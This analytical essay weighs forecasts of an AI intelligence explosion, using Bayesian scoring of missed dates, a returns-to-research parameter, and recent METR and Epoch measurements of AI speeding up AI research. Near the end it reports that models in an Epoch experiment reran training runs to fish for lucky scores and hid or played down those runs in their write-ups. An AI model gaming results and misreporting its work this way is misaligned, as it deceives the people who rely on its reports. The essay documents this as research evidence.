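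These calculations separate the timetable from the idea, but many people believe in the singularity because they believe Kurzweil. Suppose someone gives 25% to his timetable, 25% to a singularity at some unknown time from 2005 to 2105, and 50% to no singularity at all. After an uneventful 2045, the probability they give the timetable falls to 2%, and the probability they give a singularity at an unknown time falls to 23%. Their total belief in a singularity falls from 50% to about 25%. So after a missed 2045, a reader of Kurzweil could reasonably lose much more confidence in the singularity than a reader of Good.

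### The charge of endless postponement

The Australian economist John Quiggin (2026) makes a familiar complaint in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*: "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". People have joked for decades that a working fusion power station is always the same number of years away. Charles Platt made much the same complaint about AI enthusiasts in Vinge's day.

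Past predictions give some support to the joke in Quiggin's subtitle, though twenty years is too short. Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil all set their latest dates 25 to 40 years after they were writing. The joke fits Kurzweil less well because he has not moved his date, which was forty years away in 2005 and is nineteen years away now.

Quiggin's main argument doesn't depend on missed dates. His post largely reprints his review of Kurzweil's book, first put online in 2005 as *Singularity draft review*. In it he asks how much more computing people buy as it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is above 1, spending on computing rises as the price falls, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. If it is below 1, that share shrinks until computing is almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before.

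Quiggin calls this a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to 1 would keep the economy growing steadily. If performance doubles every two years, the price of computing falls a thousandfold in about twenty years. Over that time, spending on computing would halve with an elasticity of 0.9, double with 1.1, and rise more than thirtyfold with 1.5.

In 2005 the economist Quiggin thought the figure was a bit above 1. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but would not rule out unprecedented growth. He reposted the review in November 2026 with a new introduction, *The singularity and the knife-edge*, which describes one future in which superintelligent agents take over the economy and another in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but has little effect on many other fields. He mocks the postponements but still treats the question as open, calling the second future "a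 bit more plausible" while adding that "no one can tell for sure".

### Claims that no date can refute

Someone who answers every missed date by saying that the singularity will come one day never becomes less confident in it, as the last row of the table shows. The problem is that their confidence holds only because the claim no longer rules anything out.

Adams described how to make this kind of rescue. If his scheme failed to fit the facts, he wrote, a physicist should try another arrangement and "assign new values to his variables". Revising a theory is fine if the earlier failure still counts against it. Suppose a forecaster gives 95% odds for 2045, misses, and then gives 95% odds for 2085. A reader who started with 50% belief in the forecaster's theory should have about 5% after the first miss, and about a quarter of one percent after a second.

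Adams was vague about both the event and the date. He said that thought, at its limit, might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period or change as surprisingly as water turning to vapour, so a reader determined to find one of these outcomes could do so in almost any year.

Vinge's claim that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will" could be shown wrong, but not by an uneventful period alone, because a defender could reply that the singularity was not yet possible. Vinge thought bans would fail because automation's advantages are so great that somebody else would go ahead. If everyone knew how to build a superhuman machine and governments held back for a century, he would be wrong. Chalmers's argument would legitimately survive, because he listed bans among his defeaters in advance.

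The simplest way to make the claim refutable again is to set a wide time limit, which stops anyone from postponing the event forever. Chalmers, for example, allows centuries for human-level AI. But the more years a forecaster allows, the less each year without the event counts against the forecast. If someone in 2010 believed there was a 50% chance of human-level AI within three centuries, with every year equally likely, reaching 2045 without it would lower that belief only to 47%.

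A conditional claim can have a much shorter time limit. Transpolitica defines the singularity as an unprecedented break in history, triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans", that lasts perhaps a decade at most. If such AIs existed in 2035 and human affairs had changed little by 2045, the claim would have failed, regardless of when anyone had predicted the AIs would arrive. But it is hard to agree on when that decade begins. Machines that surpass mathematicians but can't run a kitchen are not comprehensively more intelligent than humans, so a defender could keep saying the decade hasn't begun. If comprehensively more intelligent machines never arrive, the claim remains untested.

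Vinge tried a third method in his 2007 talk, which was to describe what failure would look like. His explanation for a singularity that never came was that people never worked out how to write the software. He expected the following symptoms:

- Projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail in ever more spectacular ways, until walking away is the only option.
- Large, fully automatic systems fail spectacularly too. A bug in automated air traffic control, for example, could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point at once.
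- Demand for advanced hardware falls because nobody can use it properly, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails without reaching any physical barrier.
- Basic research on the materials for new chips stagnates, and simple structures such as data storage are the last to stop improving.

Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

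In 2026, by contrast, demand for computing is growing fast, and companies are building data centres to meet it. Hardware also did not level off in the early 2000s, which Vinge had named in 1993 as a sign of failure. His forecast has therefore passed tests that it could have failed, which an undated forecast of "one day" can never do. Still, the 2007 list has no numbers or deadlines, so people could argue about whether a bad year for automation had begun the Age of Failed Dreams. Software could also succeed commercially without ever becoming superhuman. In Quiggin's second future, demand for hardware would fall as Vinge described, but after AI had transformed several fields.

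### Dates that come early

The missed dates so far have been too early, but forecasts can also be too late. Five days after Quiggin's October post, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

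Todd's forecasts were often too slow. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had scored 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate.

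AI solved the problem earlier than the researchers predicted, but nobody concludes from this that they were wrong to expect it to happen. People who treat Good's missed date as a refutation of his argument should explain why an error in the other direction would not count in the same way. One possible answer is that the mathematical result showed AI could solve such a problem, while Good's machine has yet to appear.

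Todd's scores don't refute Quiggin. The forecasts Todd scored mostly concern test results, revenue and similar measures over a year or two, and Todd agrees that large effects on economic output and employment have not arrived. Progress can be faster than short-range forecasts predicted and still be far behind dates that people set decades earlier.

The score also depends on which forecasts are counted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, found that only one of five settled predictions had come true by August 2026. The failed predictions include Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than a typical expert's.

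Comparing the pace of progress with a forecast gives more information than listing the forecast's hits and misses. *AI 2027*, a scenario with many numerical predictions, described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, though they expected further slowdowns, leaving aside AI's own contribution to research. Their method allows many early tests instead of one distant one. It could also be used to excuse a failed forecast, because any pace above zero only postpones the event. At 10%, the transition would not begin until the 2040s. A forecaster who uses this method should state in advance what pace would count as failure.

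### What a met date would show

If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will deserve credit for a forecast he first made thirty years earlier. A rival who in 2005 thought every year until 2105 equally likely would have given human-level AI a 24% chance of arriving by 2029. If Kurzweil gave it 95%, and an observer began with equal confidence in both forecasters, an arrival by 2029 would raise the observer's confidence in Kurzweil from 50% to 80%. The observer should allow for luck, however, because when many forecasters name different years, one of them is likely to be close.

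The same success would be little evidence for or against an intelligence explosion. Suppose two people both accept Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI, but one expects machines to improve themselves ever faster and the other expects each improvement to be harder than the last. The arrival of human-level AI that year would fit both views, which differ about the years that follow.

Observers would also have to agree that the date had been met. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes a test from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who once wrote a post called *The Singularity Is Far*. Aaronson imagines sending the news of September 2026 back twenty years and asking whether his earlier self would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of an AI singularity. Although he still unloads the dishwasher himself, he answers "yes, absolutely".

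Aaronson's rule stops people from raising the standard each time a machine meets it. But he is working out in 2026 what he would have accepted in 2006, and someone else might have asked for more at the time. A standard written down beforehand would be better evidence. Kurzweil has already raised the requirement once, and he has three years left to say exactly which tests a machine must pass in 2029.

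## Testing the mechanism without naming a year

Whether an intelligence explosion could happen depends on the balance between two effects. Better machines do research faster, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The returns parameter φ measures which effect is stronger. Researchers can already collect evidence about φ, so they don't have to wait until 2029 or 2045 to investigate the question.

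### What the returns parameter measures

In the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, let X be the ability of machines to do AI research and g its growth rate at the start. If X begins at 1 and φ is not exactly 1, the solution is:

X = (1 − (φ − 1)gt)^(−1/(φ − 1))

When φ is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/((φ − 1)g) and X reaches infinity. If growth starts at 10% a year, this takes 20 years when φ is 1.5 and 100 years when φ is 1.1. When φ is 0.9, the bracket never reaches zero, so X is always finite.

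| Years | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4 |
| 20 | 6.19 | 7.39 | 9.31 | infinite |
| 50 | 57.7 | 148 | 1,024 | no meaningful value |
| 100 | 1,024 | 22,026 | infinite | no meaningful value |

After ten years the curves for 0.9 and 1.1 are only about 11% apart, so a short record cannot show which side of 1 the parameter is on. A longer record can. If the percentage growth rate goes from a to b while X goes from X₁ to X₂, then:

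φ = 1 + ln(b/a) / ln(X₂/X₁)

If X rises 1,024-fold and its growth rate doubles, φ is 1.1. If the growth rate halves instead, φ is 0.9. The formula contains growth rates but no calendar dates.

Progress can be slow even if φ is above 1, as the hundred years for φ = 1.1 show, and fast even if φ is below 1. Suppose φ is 0.9 but automation makes research ten times as fast at the outset. X then grows a thousandfold in ten years instead of a hundred, although its percentage growth rate halves over that time. Testing the mechanism therefore requires measuring both how much AI speeds up research today and whether the speed-up sustains itself.

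### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reasons to expect growth as fast and as prolonged as an intelligence explosion requires. He is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, and he cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds of this within forty years. He doesn't dispute anyone's date, and his objections would be the same whether machines reached that level in 2029 or 2329.

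Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers such growth so implausible in advance that only very strong evidence should persuade anyone. Showing that it is physically possible would not be enough.

Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow. The first is that ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it, so that the remaining fish are increasingly the ones that are hard to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet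 growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chip makers kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problems and not from whoever works on them.

A single slow step can also hold up a whole process. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast. Mining materials and building chip factories are likely to be slow steps.

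Physical limits are another obstacle. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

Thorstad's last reason is that faster computers do not bring proportionate gains in ability. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

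The arguments from slow steps and physical limits show that an explosion would have to end, which its defenders accept, but not that it would end early. Even a process limited to ten times its present speed would complete ten years' worth of today's research in one year. Thorstad's other two reasons for a slowdown directly concern φ.

Thorstad also denies that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is evidence for long-run growth. The example comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Thorstad argues that Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

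### How much harder ideas get

Everyone in this dispute accepts that ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad notes that several defenders of an explosion already allow for it in their models. They disagree about how much harder. Economists often describe research with an equation like this one:

dX/dt = cL^λ X^(1−β)

L is the amount of research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder as X rises. For X to keep growing at a steady percentage rate, research effort has to grow just fast enough to make up for the harder ideas. When it does:

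r = λ/β = (growth rate of X) / (growth rate of L)

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes this ratio as a common way to estimate whether AI software would improve itself explosively. Roughly, r is the number of times X doubles each time research effort doubles. If machines take over the research, effort rises in proportion to X, and replacing L with X gives φ = 1 + λ − β. So φ is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

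The same formula makes the eighteenfold drop look much less damaging. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, for a total of about 21 doublings. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, so r is about 5. If λ is 1, and if the chips had done the research themselves, with research effort doubling each time the number of transistors did, φ would have been about 1.8.

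Thorstad uses the drop against Bostrom too. Bostrom's model assumes that "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement, falls as machines become more intelligent. He supported this with Moore's law, treating the effort behind it as roughly constant. Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but he infers that recalcitrance rose, when for hardware it fell. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors. In Bostrom's model, φ approaches 2. Correcting his assumption of constant effort lowers that limit to about 1.8, which still gives an explosion.

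The remaining objection is that better hardware may not make machines much better at research. An explosion could happen even if the link between the two were quite weak. With r at about 5, each doubling of transistors would only need to raise the machines' research capacity by more than about 14%. But if each doubling added a fixed amount of research capacity, as Thorstad's examples suggest, the percentage gain would keep shrinking and eventually fall below that level.

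Whether gains look fixed or proportionate depends partly on the scale. Strength in chess and Go is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points a player gains multiplies their odds against the same opponent by ten. Steady gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad's examples from weather and protein folding do not have this weakness.

Thorstad invites defenders to supply a measure of ability that consistently grows exponentially, and says that none has done so. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, has since offered a candidate. It measured software tasks by how long they take people, and reported in 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This answers Thorstad for one kind of work, but it does not show that self-improvement would continue the trend, because companies were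 also spending exponentially more on computing over the same years.

Yudkowsky had replied to much of this argument before Thorstad made it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he treated the whole dispute as a question about the returns to "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using the ability it has to build better minds. He argued that the history of technology is a poor guide to this, because the brains of the people who kept Moore's law going did not improve along with the chips. He preferred the evidence of human evolution. Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with no sign that each gain took much longer than the one before.

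Both of Yudkowsky's points have limits. Moore's law is a poor guide to what researchers could do if they were themselves improving, but it is still evidence of how quickly problems get harder, and the estimate of r uses it only for that. The record of human evolution stops at the human level, whereas Thorstad's doubts are mainly about what happens many orders of magnitude beyond that.

### Improving software with the same chips

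A chip factory takes years to build, so recent work has concentrated on software. In a software intelligence explosion, machines discover better algorithms and training methods while the supply of chips stays roughly constant. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, published two papers on this possibility in 2025.

Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r for AI software could well be above 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden then estimated the explosion's duration, putting r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They guessed that if AI fully automated AI research, whenever that happened, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within a single year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Their range for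 r also extends well below 1, so they take seriously the possibility that progress would fizzle out.

Any such estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is hard to measure because some algorithms help only slightly in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. AI companies have been making their training runs larger every year, so part of what looks like better software is the effect of more computing power. That part would disappear if the supply of chips were fixed.

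Davidson illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Its old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had tried its new algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the old ones might have needed just 2.5 × 10^25 to match them, and the new algorithms would appear to be 2.5 times as efficient.

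Davidson thinks the bias is probably small if companies measure their progress every few months, but even a small bias could change the answer. In his example, correcting for scale lowers both the growth rate of efficiency and r by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9, which is below the threshold.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, which could be a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. If a company acquired a million machine researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, the same kind of quantity that Nordhaus examined for the whole economy. If this elasticity is well below 1, adding researchers without adding chips soon achieves almost nothing.

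Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing power could easily replace each other. In a second model, which assumed that useful experiments need more computing power as the leading AI models grow, they could hardly replace each other at all. A software explosion would be possible under the first result but probably not under the second, and the data did not show which model was right.

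### How much AI speeds up AI research

Better evidence is beginning to come from inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, staffing and computing power.

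METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

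METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

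The assessment is good evidence that AI speeds up research. It is weaker evidence that the speed-up sustains itself, because a single much better tool could double the pace of research once without raising it further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's released models fit a single jump when its Mythos model appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after, but that scores from unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, the pace has risen along with the models' abilities, as it would if φ were above 1. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing over the same period, and the formula for φ overestimates it if outside inputs are also raising the growth rate.

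Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why even a steady doubled pace would be demanding. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in four steps:

1. A model's ability depends on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must do so by more than a factor of two for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, and widens this to between two and three to allow for uncertainty.
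2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so by a factor of between four and nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the necessary increase in labour grows over time. After several months of faster progress, it might be about ten.
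4. To keep even the doubled pace, AI has to go on adding more and more labour, because the number of human researchers is growing only at its old rate.

At the last step, measuring the speed-up is not enough to determine φ. If better models add labour faster than ideas get harder to find, the pace of progress keeps rising. If they add it more slowly, the pace falls back. A measured doubling is consistent with either case. The naive extrapolation Cotra describes, in which the acceleration compounds and superintelligence follows within a year, assumes the first.

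Cotra notes that a tenfold increase in labour roughly matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own increase at about twelvefold. Such reports are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

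The 80% figure is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the computing power used to train finished models, so METR's finding about training does not rule it out. After accounting for it, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. In that model, tripling the rate of progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if computing power stays fixed, but about 4.2 times if the company also doubles its computing power for experiments.

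Tadepalli's correction affects self-sustaining growth even more than it affects the speed-up. A company that buys chips because its AI is useful is still in a feedback loop, but that loop depends on money and factories, so it cannot run as fast as one that depends only on software.

A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the models were randomly assigned, this difference is unlikely to come from better researchers choosing the better model. But the pilot covered only one task, and because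 it compared two models with each other, it does not show how fast people would have worked without AI. It also does not measure φ, because nobody used the faster program to build a better model and then repeated the experiment.

Companies also publish indirect measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes counts of experiments and of changed lines of code. Neither count shows a speed-up by itself, since a company can run more experiments and change more code without learning more.

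### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has a formal rule for deciding when AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. As Cotra describes it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current models.

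So the statement is evidence of what Anthropic believes, and its staff can see data that outsiders cannot. But it does not measure the speed-up or φ. A company could meet the same threshold on expectations alone and then see no acceleration. As with a dated forecast, only later events can confirm the statement.

Others think the observations are already strong enough. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

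### Whether machines can do the research alone

Good's argument requires machines that design better machines by themselves, and a tool that makes people faster is not yet such a machine. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability, in which Epoch AI checked whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently invented, without having seen theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each got a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of AI chip time, but no internet access.

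Neither model came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The models hid or played down these repeated runs in their write-ups, so a person would have to check everything they reported.

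The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither fully matched it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. They also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a related experiment in July 2026 for CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton. They gave AI agents research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, and asked those researchers to judge the results. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) notes that the team wrote down its predictions before the agents began, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome afterwards. On two questions, the agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. A second model working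 with different software failed in the same ways.

These failures are compatible with METR's doubled pace, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to replace them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The two experiments are a small sample, covering three research problems in total. They show that the loop in Good's argument still needed people in 2026, but not whether φ will be above 1 once the loop can run without them.

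### What would count against an explosion

Suppose machines do nearly all of a company's research while the company keeps the same supply of chips. If its algorithms then improve more and more slowly in percentage terms, r is below 1 and there is no software explosion, whatever the year. If they improve faster and faster, r is above 1 for the time being. Since r could change as machines improve, a defender of the idea should say beforehand how far the growth should continue, for example until algorithms are a thousand times as efficient. Otherwise the defender could respond to every slowdown by predicting that r will rise after the next breakthrough.

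Companies could begin a version of this test before they automate anything. Davidson asks them to train their newest algorithms with the same amount of computing power they used last year, to remove the bias from larger training runs, and to publish the results. Combined with records of how much research effort went into the algorithms, the results would give a better estimate of r. METR's staff have seen some of the relevant data at Anthropic, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic redacted those estimates and details of bottlenecks from the public version, on the grounds that such confidential information could speed up its competitors.
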